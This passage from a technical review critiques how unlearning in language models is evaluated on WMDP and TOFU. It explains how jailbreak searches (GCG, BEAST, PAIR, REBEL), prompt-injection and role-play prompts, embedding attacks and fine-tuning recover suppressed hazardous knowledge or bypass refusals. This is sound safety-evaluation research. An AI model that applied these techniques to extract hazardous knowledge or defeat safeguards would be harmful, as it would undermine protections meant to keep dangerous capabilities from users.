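| Original | Not reported | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

The RMU model resists every attack, but it has also lost more than half of its MMLU score above guessing, and it does no better than chance on safe biology questions. It may be failing hazardous questions because it fails most biology questions. The RMU model for cybersecurity does even worse, scoring 23.0% on MMLU and 25% on the boundary questions, so we can't infer anything about its knowledge of cybersecurity from its 26.6% on hazardous questions under attack.

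The training settings may be the cause. Diamant and colleagues tuned RMU for Llama themselves, with α set to 5. If α is the weight on the retain part of the loss, as in the usual formula, 5 is far below the 1,200 that Dang and colleagues used. For Zephyr, Diamant and colleagues used weights published by RMU's developers. That model's MMLU score is only about a point below the original's, but its score on the boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%, a loss that MMLU alone would not have revealed.

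But general damage can't fully explain RMU's resistance. SimNPO did about as badly as RMU on MMLU and the boundary questions, yet GCG raised its hazardous score to 60.1%. Some of SimNPO's apparent damage was probably suppression that the right prompt could lift. Diamant and colleagues could have tested this for RMU by putting the GCG text in front of the safe questions too, but they report no such test. If the RMU model answered safe biology questions well with that text and still failed the hazardous ones, the case for removal would be much stronger.

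When the prompt included other boundary questions with their answers as examples, the ELM version of Zephyr rose from 28% to 93% on the boundary questions, so it had kept nearly all of this safe knowledge despite its low initial score. With the same kind of examples, the RMU version fell from 47% to 25%, while the original model scored 99%. The examples disrupted the RMU version's answers even on safe subjects, so the failure of similar examples to recover hazardous knowledge from it is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

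The boundary questions also seem to be much easier than the hazardous ones. Both original models answer at least 96% of them correctly, compared with 42% to 69% of the WMDP questions. GPT-5.2 may have written options that make the right answer easy to spot. A fall from 100% to 26% is far too large to be due to chance, but a gap of five or ten points between two methods could be, because there are only 100 questions.

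### What belongs in a worst-case score

The main robustness score in WMDP++, called Max-JB, is the highest accuracy under GCG, DIA-I or Crescendo. For SimNPO on Zephyr, this gives 41.4% in biology, although the model scores 45.6% with no attack. The same thing happens in cybersecurity, with 33.5% under the best attack and 34.0% without one. An attacker can always send the plain question, so a worst-case score has to include it:

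worst-case accuracy = max{s(no attack), s(p₁), …, s(pₖ)},

where s is accuracy over the whole question set and p₁ to pₖ are the attacks. On this definition, SimNPO's score in biology is 45.6%.

Max-JB also leaves out the example questions, which produced the highest score for ELM on Zephyr. Examples from high-school and college biology raised the ELM model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 26.6% to 55.8%, slightly above Crescendo's 54.1%. Accuracy reached 47.1% with boundary questions as examples and only 39.7% with hazardous ones. The original Zephyr did slightly worse with examples than without, so better test-taking doesn't explain the gain. The results also fit the suspicion that the hazardous examples used by Jang and colleagues triggered the suppression.

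The maximum must be taken over each attack's accuracy on the whole question set, as in Max-JB. Counting a question as answered whenever any attack succeeds would give the model credit for lucky guesses. This is a particular problem for methods such as *REBEL* (2026), in which an attacker model searches for a new prompt for every question.

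## REBEL: a separate search for every question

*REBEL*, a method from February 2026, tries up to 4,220 prompts on a single question and counts the question as recovered if any of them works. Against one unlearned model, it recovered the marked answer to 93% of a sample of WMDP biology questions. The original model answers only about 70% of such questions correctly, so some of these successes are very unlikely to be recovered knowledge. REBEL's results on open-ended questions are more informative because a guess is less likely to be right, but neither set of results is compared with those from a model that never learned the answers.

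### The search

REBEL is an evolutionary search, which means that it produces many versions of a prompt, keeps the best and varies those again. Its developers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as both attacker and judge. For each question, the search runs as follows:

1. The attacker receives the question and the correct answer, and writes 1,500 versions of the question.
2. The target answers every version, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. For open-ended questions, the judge compares the reply with the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability of the correct option, as a share of the total for all the options.
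3. If a version succeeds, the search stops. Otherwise REBEL keeps the 20 versions with the highest scores.
4. The attacker rewrites each survivor, changing a poor prompt completely and a good one only slightly. The new versions go back to step 2.

There are up to five rounds, with fewer survivors each time, so the maximum number of prompts is

1,500 + 20 × 80 + 12 × 50 + 8 × 40 + 5 × 40 = 4,220.

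On a multiple-choice question, a version succeeds as soon as the option marked correct is the most probable. The attacker sees the probability of every option and is instructed to refute the leading wrong option and add keywords unique to the correct answer. The instructions for open-ended questions forbid including any part of the answer, while those for multiple-choice questions forbid only listing the options.

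The attacker can also change the meaning of the question. In one published success, the original question is about which option has the worst effect, and the rewrite is about which is least effective at a particular task. Another rewrite turns a question about whether something is possible into one about whether it always works. A model could answer the rewritten question with the letter marked correct without knowing the answer to the original.

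### Results on WMDP

REBEL's developers compared it with repeated sampling. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, had pointed out that most unlearning tests read only the model's most probable reply, while deployed chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability. An answer that almost never appears in one reply may appear in one of a hundred. They therefore defined

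leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k),

where S_j is the leakage score of the j-th independent reply to the same prompt. Suppose that 2 of 200 sampled replies leak the answer. One reply drawn from the 200 has a 1% chance of leaking it, but a set of 100 has a 75% chance of containing at least one leak.

These are the results for 100 WMDP biology questions and unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

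| Method | Plain question | 10 replies | 100 replies | 1,000 replies | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK-NLL | 32% | 50% | 58% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 33% | 42% | 51% | 85% |
| IDK-DPO | 28% | 31% | 51% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 32% | 39% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 22% | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff | 21% | 23% | 23% | 24% | 31% |

IDK-NLL and IDK-DPO train a model to say it doesn't know, so they resemble refusal training. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is less likely to produce the forbidden tokens.

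Che and colleagues measured the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on WMDP biology at 70%. They used a different set of questions, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A model with 70% accuracy overall would score between about 61% and 79% on 95% of random samples of 100 questions. If the original accuracy is taken as 70%, the search recovered (93 − 32) / (70 − 32), or 161%, of the gap for IDK-NLL and 134% for UNDIAL. An attack can't recover more knowledge than the model had, so the search must also produce correct letters in some other way. REBEL's developers didn't run the search on the original model, which might well have scored close to 100% under it.

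### Repeated guesses

Ten independent random guesses among four options include the right one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10), so luck could explain a correct answer. Real models can stay far below this rate because their guesses are correlated. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of q on each try, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at one in a million, 1,000 tries include a correct answer only about 0.1% of the time. A model that strongly prefers the letter A will therefore keep answering A, and will be right only on the questions where A is correct.

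SimNPO and GradDiff look like this in the table, where 1,000 replies add only three or four questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues saw an extreme case in an NPO version of Zephyr-7B, which scored 26% on WMDP biology however often they sampled it. When they added a fifth option meaning "I don't know", the model chose it on more than 90% of the questions.

REBEL varies the prompt, which can change a model's preferred letter in ways that repeated sampling can't. But this added only 10 or 11 correct answers for GradDiff and SimNPO, so the number of tries alone doesn't explain the 93%. The result also depends on how easily a model's choice of letter changes.

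A low score under REBEL is weak evidence of removal for the same reason. Diamant and colleagues' GCG text brought a SimNPO version of Llama to 60.1% on WMDP biology, nearly twice REBEL's 33%. The two SimNPO models may have different weights, but a persistent bias toward one answer letter could have kept REBEL from detecting much of the model's knowledge.

### Answer forcing

A search can also push a model to the marked option whether or not the model knows the answer. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how much control a short prompt gives over a model's next token. They searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of passages from Wikipedia. They could make the true next token the model's top choice at least 97% of the time, and could do the same for any of the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became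 the most likely after adding four or fewer tokens. After a multiple-choice question, all four letters are usually among the most likely tokens, so a good search should often be able to produce any of them.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, found that each bit of input an attacker controls gives control over a similar amount of output. Choosing one option out of four takes two bits, while choosing one prompt out of 4,220 supplies about 12, before counting anything the attacker deliberately adds to the text. This is only a rough guide, since the results for SimNPO and GradDiff barely changed, but it shows how little a search has to contribute to each answer.

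The danger is greatest when every question gets its own search. Let h_i(p) be 1 if prompt p produces the marked option on question i, and 0 otherwise. For n questions, the two kinds of success rate are

universal: max over p of (1/n) Σ h_i(p)

per question: (1/n) Σ max over p of h_i(p).

The per-question rate can never be lower than the universal rate, and it can be far higher for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, a model with no knowledge of biology could be tested with four prompts, one that makes it answer A to every question, another B, another C and another D. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, each prompt scores 25%, so the universal rate is 25%. The per-question rate is 100%, because each question has a prompt that produces the correct answer.

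This undermines the main argument for REBEL, which is that if information has truly been removed from a model, "no purely prompt-based attacker should be able to reliably recover" it. The argument works when the model has to supply the information itself. But on a multiple-choice question, a model without the information still ranks one of the printed options first, and that option may be the correct one. REBEL also doesn't test whether recovery is reliable. A model that still has the information should give the correct answer under many different prompts, but REBEL stops after one success.

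### Open-ended questions about invented authors

Scoring written answers removes most of the advantage of guessing letters. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that accuracy on WMDP biology under the improved GCG attack was 53.9% when they compared letters, but 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. Forcing the model to choose a letter could explain part of that difference, as could an unlearned model's tendency to write gibberish.

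REBEL's open-ended test uses TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors invented by GPT-4. Researchers first teach a model all the facts and then make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them anywhere else. These are REBEL's results for the 10% version, which has 400 questions to forget, on a model with one billion parameters:

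| Method | Plain question | 1,000 replies | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 4.8% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| IDK-DPO | 0% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| IDK-NLL | 0.5% | 3.3% | 22.0% |
| RMU | 0.3% | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

AltPO trains a model to prefer plausible false answers to the true ones.

These rates are better evidence of surviving knowledge than the WMDP rates. The judge's instructions require a full name, an exact phrase or a very close paraphrase, and an expert who reviewed its decisions found no false positives among the highest scores. The rates are also much lower. The rate for IDK-NLL was 22%, compared with 93% on WMDP, but the two tests used different models and material, so the difference in scoring may not be the only reason.

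Successful prompts can still hint at the answer, as they did for PAIR on WMDP. The paper includes three successful TOFU attacks, and a model without the relevant knowledge might have guessed the answer in all of them. In one, the plain question is about an author's genre, but the successful prompt is about which "universe" the author's work belongs to, and the model answers Star Wars. Another prompt is about where an author's novels are set, and the model could have inferred a South Asian setting from the author's name. The third mentions challenges within an author's community, and the hidden answer is that the author is LGBTQ+.

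The attacker also broke the rule against including the answer in its prompts. In a published example from the 5% version, the hidden answer names the city where an author grew up, and the winning prompt contains that city. The target had already named the city in reply to the plain question, but the judge missed it, so this fact had not been removed. Still, a rule in the attacker's instructions isn't enough to keep answers out of its prompts.

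Gupta and colleagues adapted REBEL's method in August 2026, using the 1% version of TOFU, which has 40 questions about two authors. They started from eight kinds of prompt in four categories and had the attacker rewrite the ones that failed. These are the average success rates over four unlearning methods (NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU):

| Category | What the prompts do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
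| Prompt injection | Claim authority or imitate system instructions | 86.6% |
| Role-play | Give the model a persona | 80.0% |
| Knowledge routing | Start a passage for the model to complete | 80.0% |
| Rephrasing | Ask directly, hypothetically, as multiple choice or step by step | 70.3% |

SimNPO averaged 74.7% and AltPO 75.3%, both between NPO and RMU. All four models had scored between 0.77 and 0.999 on Forget Quality, a standard measure of how closely a model's behavior matches that of a model that never saw the forgotten facts. Gupta and colleagues conclude that good scores on ordinary questions don't establish robustness.

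The exact rates are not very reliable, partly because of the judge's errors and partly because the comparison figure of 87.5% is for an "unprotected base model" that the paper doesn't clearly define. This is probably the model that had learned about all the authors and unlearned none. But the paper also uses "base" for Llama before it learned about them, and if that is the meaning here, a model with no knowledge of the authors leaked more than any of the unlearned models.

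The leakage scores may also be noisy. The correlation between any two methods' scores was at most 0.29. It should have been higher if leaks came mainly from facts that are easy to guess or that the shared starting model knew especially well, because the same questions would then leak under every method.

Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages without adding any attack, and only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. They scored these replies by word overlap with the reference answer, so the figure isn't comparable with the judge's. Leak rates ranged from zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese to 10% in German. Gupta and colleagues don't describe translating the replies back into English, and without that step a correct answer in Arabic script would share almost no words with an English reference.

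### Controls that would separate knowledge from forcing

The clearest control is to run the same search on a model that never learned the material. Researchers saw the need for this control before anyone used prompt searches to test unlearning. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) asked whether the facts obtained with an optimized prompt give a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains, since the prompt can also pick up information from the examples used to fit it. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) notes that such prompts can obtain correct facts even from models with random weights.

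Reisizadeh and colleagues included this control for repeated sampling on TOFU. They compared unlearned models with one trained without the authors to be forgotten, and counted a leak when another model judged that a reply implied the correct answer:

| Model | One reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
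| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 10.9% | 55.2% |

With 128 tries, the reference model, which had never seen the facts, still "leaked" 62.2% of them. Some facts, such as an author's gender, are easy to guess, and the model had learned what typical answers look like from the other 180 authors. The original model leaked 88.6% and the NPO model 74.5%, so NPO left (74.5 − 62.2) / (88.6 − 62.2), or 47%, of the difference between the original and reference models. Without the reference model, NPO would look like an almost complete failure. GradDiff left 81% of the difference, which confirms that it removed little.

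The same control works for a prompt search. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained so that the developer can switch off the neurons that store a particular source, in this case the Harry Potter books. The researchers used GCG to find the shortest prompts that made it reproduce passages from the books. With those neurons off, the model resisted this search about as well as a model trained without the books. The researchers also found facts in individual Wikipedia articles that a model retrained without the article could still predict, and a tester shouldn't count those as failures of unlearning.

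For WMDP, this control needs a model whose developers filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. An easier test is to aim the same search at a wrong option. The tester picks one of the three wrong letters at random, tells the attacker that it is correct, and runs the search with the same limits. If REBEL reached the right option on 93% of questions, that would be almost no evidence that the knowledge survived if it also reached a wrong option on 90%, but much stronger evidence if it reached the wrong one on only 30%. The wrong-option test doesn't fully account for hints, though. An attacker that knows biology may be better at hinting at a true answer than at inventing support for a false one, which would raise the success rate on right options even if the target didn't know the answers.

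A tester can also take the prompts that worked on some questions and try them on others. A prompt that forces the letter C won't help on a question whose answer is B, and neither will a hint about a different question. Che and colleagues used universal prompts for this reason. REBEL's multiple-choice attacks would be hard to test this way because the attacker rewrites the question itself. A tester would first have to limit the attacker to writing text around the question. The REBEL paper reports none of these three controls.

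Feng and colleagues suspect that even a universal prompt could supply the answers itself. They calculate that the 100-token attack text used by Łucki and colleagues can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct letters for 55% of the WMDP biology questions take up about 1,430. The text could therefore hold enough information to produce the reported score without drawing on the model's knowledge. But 1,500 bits is only the most the text could hold. The search fitted the text to just six questions and had no access to the other answers, so it could hardly have encoded them.

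Feng and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorized them, then used seven of the questions to fit an attack text to this model. The same text raised the ordinary model's accuracy on the full set from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. The text may instead have helped the model use biology it already knew, much as a good prompt helps any small model with multiple-choice questions. They could have distinguished the two explanations by fitting a second text to the ordinary model and comparing the gains, but they don't report doing this.

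## Eleven attacks on sixty-five unlearned models

When a prompt search fails, either the knowledge is gone or the search was too weak. To try to tell these apart, Che and colleagues ran five input-space attacks and six model tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations, on 65 unlearned models. Before the attacks, RR had the best score of any unlearning method. The best prompt raised its accuracy on WMDP biology from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. Prompts therefore recovered about 5% of the accuracy lost to unlearning, and tampering recovered about 91%.

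### The models and the attacks

All the models started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU, RMU+LAT, RepNoise, ELM, RR, TAR and PB&J. RMU+LAT is RMU with added training against disturbances to the activations. RepNoise makes the activations for hazardous text resemble random noise. PB&J uses projections of the activations chosen to hurt performance on the forget set as much as possible while changing other outputs as little as possible. The researchers saved eight checkpoints (copies of the weights) at even intervals during each training run, which gave them 64 models. The sixty-fifth was a TAR model that its developers had published.

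| Attack | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GCG and AutoPrompt | Text | Gradients guide a search for tokens |
| BEAST | Text | Token probabilities guide the search |
| PAIR | Text | Another model writes and revises a suffix |
| Human prompt | Text | The researchers write an introduction by hand |
| Embedding attack | Activations | Alters the vectors that encode the prompt's opening words |
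| Latent attack | Activations | Does the same at layer 5 |
| Pruning | Weights | Removes the 15% of weights that matter least |
| Benign LoRA fine-tuning | Weights | Trains small added matrices on Wikipedia text |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Weights | Trains small added matrices on biology papers |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | Trains all the weights on biology papers |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16, the setting used here, trains 131,072.

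The attacks were all universal. For the prompt, embedding and latent attacks, Che and colleagues used 64 WMDP questions that they kept out of the test. PAIR normally writes a new prompt for each question, so they changed it to write one suffix for all the questions and revise it based on overall accuracy. This prevents the attacker from hinting at the answer to a particular question, the problem that kept PAIR out of WMDP++. It also prevents the attacker from learning from the model's reply to each question.

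### How BEAST builds its text

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, introduced BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack). GCG swaps tokens in a string of fixed length, but BEAST writes its string from left to right and needs no gradients:

1. The model reads the request and assigns probabilities to the next token. BEAST draws k₁ tokens at random according to these probabilities, and each one starts a candidate string.
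2. For each candidate, it draws k₂ possible next tokens in the same way, which gives k₁ × k₂ longer strings.
3. It measures how likely each string makes the target output.
4. It keeps the k₁ best strings and returns to step 2 until they reach the planned length.

The measure in step 3 is the perplexity of the target,

L(x) = exp(−(1/d) Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)),

where x is the prompt with the candidate string, t₁ to t_d are the tokens of the target, and a lower value is better. If k₁ and k₂ are both 5, BEAST compares 25 strings at each step. This makes it fast. On Vicuna-7B, Sadasivan and colleagues reported an 89% success rate within a minute per request on one graphics processor, while a gradient-based rival took more than an hour to reach 70%. They judged success by looking for stock refusal phrases, so these rates say little about whether the answers were correct.

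BEAST draws tokens from the model's own predictions, so attack text placed after the answer options might include words copied from those options. Che and colleagues therefore placed the attack text between the question and the options.

### The unlearning score

To compare methods before any attack, Che and colleagues combined the loss of hazardous knowledge and the loss of general ability in one number:

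unlearning score = [(W − W′) − (G − G′)] / (W − 0.25).

W is the original model's accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions, and G is its general ability. W′ and G′ are the same measures after unlearning, and 0.25 is the accuracy of guessing. Half of G comes from MT-Bench, which requires long written answers, and a quarter each from MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice tests. MT-Bench gets more weight because it is the only one of the three that measures fluency. The original model scores 0, and a model whose biology accuracy falls to 0.25 with no loss of general ability scores 1.

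For RR, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 0.70 to 0.26, while general ability fell only from about 0.65 to 0.64. The score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. The calculation doesn't include any attacks, so the score can't show whether the capability was removed or only suppressed.

### What the attacks recovered

For each method, Che and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. The shares in brackets are the shares of the gap recovered:

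| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% (5%) | 66% (91%) |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% (30%) | 71% (102%) |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% (3%) | 64% (85%) |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% (18%) | 57% (70%) |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% (2%) | 65% (88%) |
| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% (18%) | 64% (84%) |
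| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% (4%) | 67% (93%) |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% (2%) | 36% (19%) |

Tampering brought both RR and ELM close to the original accuracy, so the prompt results mainly show that RR's suppression is harder to undo with text. A tester with only those results would instead conclude that RR had removed much more than ELM.

TAR is the only method that tampering failed to reverse, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, and Che and colleagues found that the model often had difficulty writing fluently. General damage can't fully explain TAR's resistance, because GradDiff scored almost as low, at 1.3, and tampering still brought it to 67%. TAR's training against simulated fine-tuning may also have helped, since three of the six tampering attacks fine-tune the model.

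Retraining doesn't affect all damaged models the same way. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 1.2 points from retraining. Retraining a damaged version of another base model partly restored its general ability but not the targeted knowledge.

A more determined attacker might also get further with TAR. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing harmful requests under nine tampering attacks, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Every model, including versions defended with RR, LAT and TAR, had a worst harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, with at most a 10% loss on MMLU-Pro. These results are about refusals, but they suggest that testing an attack with fixed settings can underestimate what tampering can do.

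The prompt attacks could also have been stronger. Che and colleagues list 10 to 50 backward passes for GCG, which implies as many search steps, whereas Nasr and colleagues describe 500 as typical. Jang and colleagues' Hindi filler brought an ELM version of the same Llama model to 54.7%, compared with 38% in the table. The gap between prompts and tampering is therefore partly due to the particular prompt attacks used. For RR, however, the ten altered prompts that Jang and colleagues tried did no better.

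### Compute and the number of steps

A forward pass runs the model on some input, and a backward pass computes gradients. These are the passes that Che and colleagues report for building each attack:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Embedding or latent attack | 600 | 600 |
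| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The passes differ in size, since one fine-tuning pass can process 64 long extracts at once. Even so, fine-tuning was effective and took little compute.

The paper's claim that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo unlearning needs a qualification. Che and colleagues write that every fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes four runs with 400 examples each, one listed at 25 steps and the other three at 50. The run listed at 25 steps went through its 400 examples twice in batches of 16, which would take 50 steps.

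This discrepancy doesn't affect the shortest run, which took a single step on 64 extracts from the retain set, which contains harmless biology papers. That step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals knowledge or teaches it

Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge a model already has, but it can also easily add knowledge, even when the training data and test questions seem unrelated. Feng and colleagues showed this with 2,000 multiple-choice questions they wrote about the invented authors in TOFU. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the others, although it had never seen the facts needed to answer them. It may have learned patterns in how GPT-4 invents authors, or in how the wrong options differ from the right ones. A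 tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might mistake it for recovered knowledge.

This objection is serious for the runs in which Che and colleagues trained on the forget set, because those papers contain the material the model was supposed to lose. It is much less convincing for the single-step run. The 64 extracts contained at most 32,768 tokens of harmless biology, and a gain of 25 points on WMDP biology means about 300 more correct answers. One small update could hardly teach that many facts, but it could disable a mechanism that was hiding them. Doshi and Stickland's result supports the same conclusion, since they restored an RMU model with ordinary web text. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the retraining data give no direct information about the test questions.

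Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment around the objection. They define removal in terms of information. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

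I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Even someone who could read the unlearned weights perfectly would then have to guess the year.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so they estimated it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
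2. Make the model unlearn both sets.
3. Retrain it on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Retraining on T may undo a general tendency to hide such facts, but it shouldn't teach the model anything about V. Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. They tested GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Their datasets included dates of 20th-century events and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, to check that unlearning had done more than block one format.

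Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for all three methods when the facts came from pretraining and unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This measure is more generous than the share of the gap recovered, because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scores 70%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% means that the unlearned model keeps about 81% of the original's score above chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

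The experiment included a control with randomly generated birthdays that were not in Llama's training data. After retraining on some of them, Llama scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so learning some birthdays taught it almost nothing about the others. Deeb and Roger could be sure of this only for the birthdays, because Llama had already learned much of the material in the other datasets.

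They also built a model that they knew still contained facts it had been trained to unlearn. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning therefore didn't change the layers that had learned the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%.

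In the ordinary birthday experiment, where the researchers had no such guarantee, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, about what guessing would produce. Facts learned in a short round of extra training may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, can make unlearning look more robust than it would be for real hazardous knowledge.

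A failed retraining attack doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't recover the others. Retraining on some facts and testing on others also can't assess skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

Newer methods have made this limitation more important. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of split on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.0% on WMDP biology before unlearning. Retraining raised an RMU model's score from 26.7% to 49.8%, but a model unlearned with a combination of newer techniques rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%. The second model's MMLU score was only 0.6 points below the original's, so general damage can't explain its resistance to retraining.

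Their explanation is that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes these directions, and retraining on similar text easily changes them back. They estimate the share of a change that retraining reverses as

1 − exp(−c σ² T),

where σ² is how much the activations vary in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.5, ten steps reverse more than 99% of the change. If it is 0.005, they reverse only 5%. The new method therefore concentrates its changes in directions with little variation. This makes the knowledge harder to recover by retraining, which is a different thing from removing it, and Xiao and colleagues leave tests with jailbreaks to future work.

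*DETER* (2026) measures how much teaching a model needs instead of trying to rule teaching out. It counts the tokens of biomedical text a model needs to reach the level of one trained on unfiltered data. By this measure, active suppression during pretraining was more durable than filtering alone or applying unlearning to a finished model.

### Attacks on the embeddings

Embedding attacks share features of both prompts and tampering. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. An embedding attack supplies vectors directly, and they need not belong to any real token, so it can't be typed into a chat window. Like a prompt, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but Che and colleagues count it as tampering because it requires access to the model's internals.

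This freedom makes the search much easier. GCG has to test token swaps one by one, but an embedding attack can follow the gradient directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, repeated the update

e ← e − α · sign(∇L),

where e is the attack vector, α is the step size and L measures how far the model is from giving the target reply. They attacked a version of Llama 2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model scored 34.5%, the unlearned model 3.6%, and the unlearned model under a universal attack 30.9%. The target replies never contained the answers.

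By these figures, recovery was 88%, but the comparison favors the attack because a question counted as recovered if any of 20 attempts produced the answer, while the scores without an attack came from single attempts. Sampling 100 replies per question without an embedding attack reached 27.8%. Repeated attempts could account for much of the gain, although either result shows that the model still produced many of the answers.

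An embedding can also carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 provides about 15 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. Answer forcing is therefore a greater risk with embeddings than with text, which makes tests on new questions more important. An attack that Schwinn and colleagues fitted to a quarter of the questions still reached 28.6% on the rest.

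A successful embedding attack doesn't show that a text prompt would work. Schwinn and colleagues replaced each attack vector with the nearest real token, and the resulting text was ineffective. They did bypass refusals with text prompts by first using an embedding attack to make Llama 2 willing to write jailbreaks. Its prompts succeeded on 43.6% of new requests, with 200 prompts per request.

### How similar the attacks are

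Che and colleagues also used the 65 models to test whether different attacks exploit different weaknesses. They made a table with a row for each model, a column for each attack, and the gain in accuracy in each cell. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for the most variation in a table. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation, which they take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

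The attacks' results might also rise and fall together simply because the checkpoints differ in how much knowledge they have lost. An early checkpoint has lost little, so every attack on it gains little, while a late checkpoint leaves room for large gains. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving less weight to models with low unlearning scores. But the 64 checkpoints come from only eight training runs on one base model, so they provide much less evidence than 64 unrelated models would.

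The five input-space attacks gave especially similar results, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Squaring these shows that one attack's results can predict 61% to 94% of the variation in another's. A tester who has already run GCG therefore learns little by adding AutoPrompt, and the failure of all five attacks is much weaker evidence of removal than five independent failures would be. Their agreement also doesn't make them accurate, since all five recovered almost nothing from RR. Tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with the input-space attacks and with one another.

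### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

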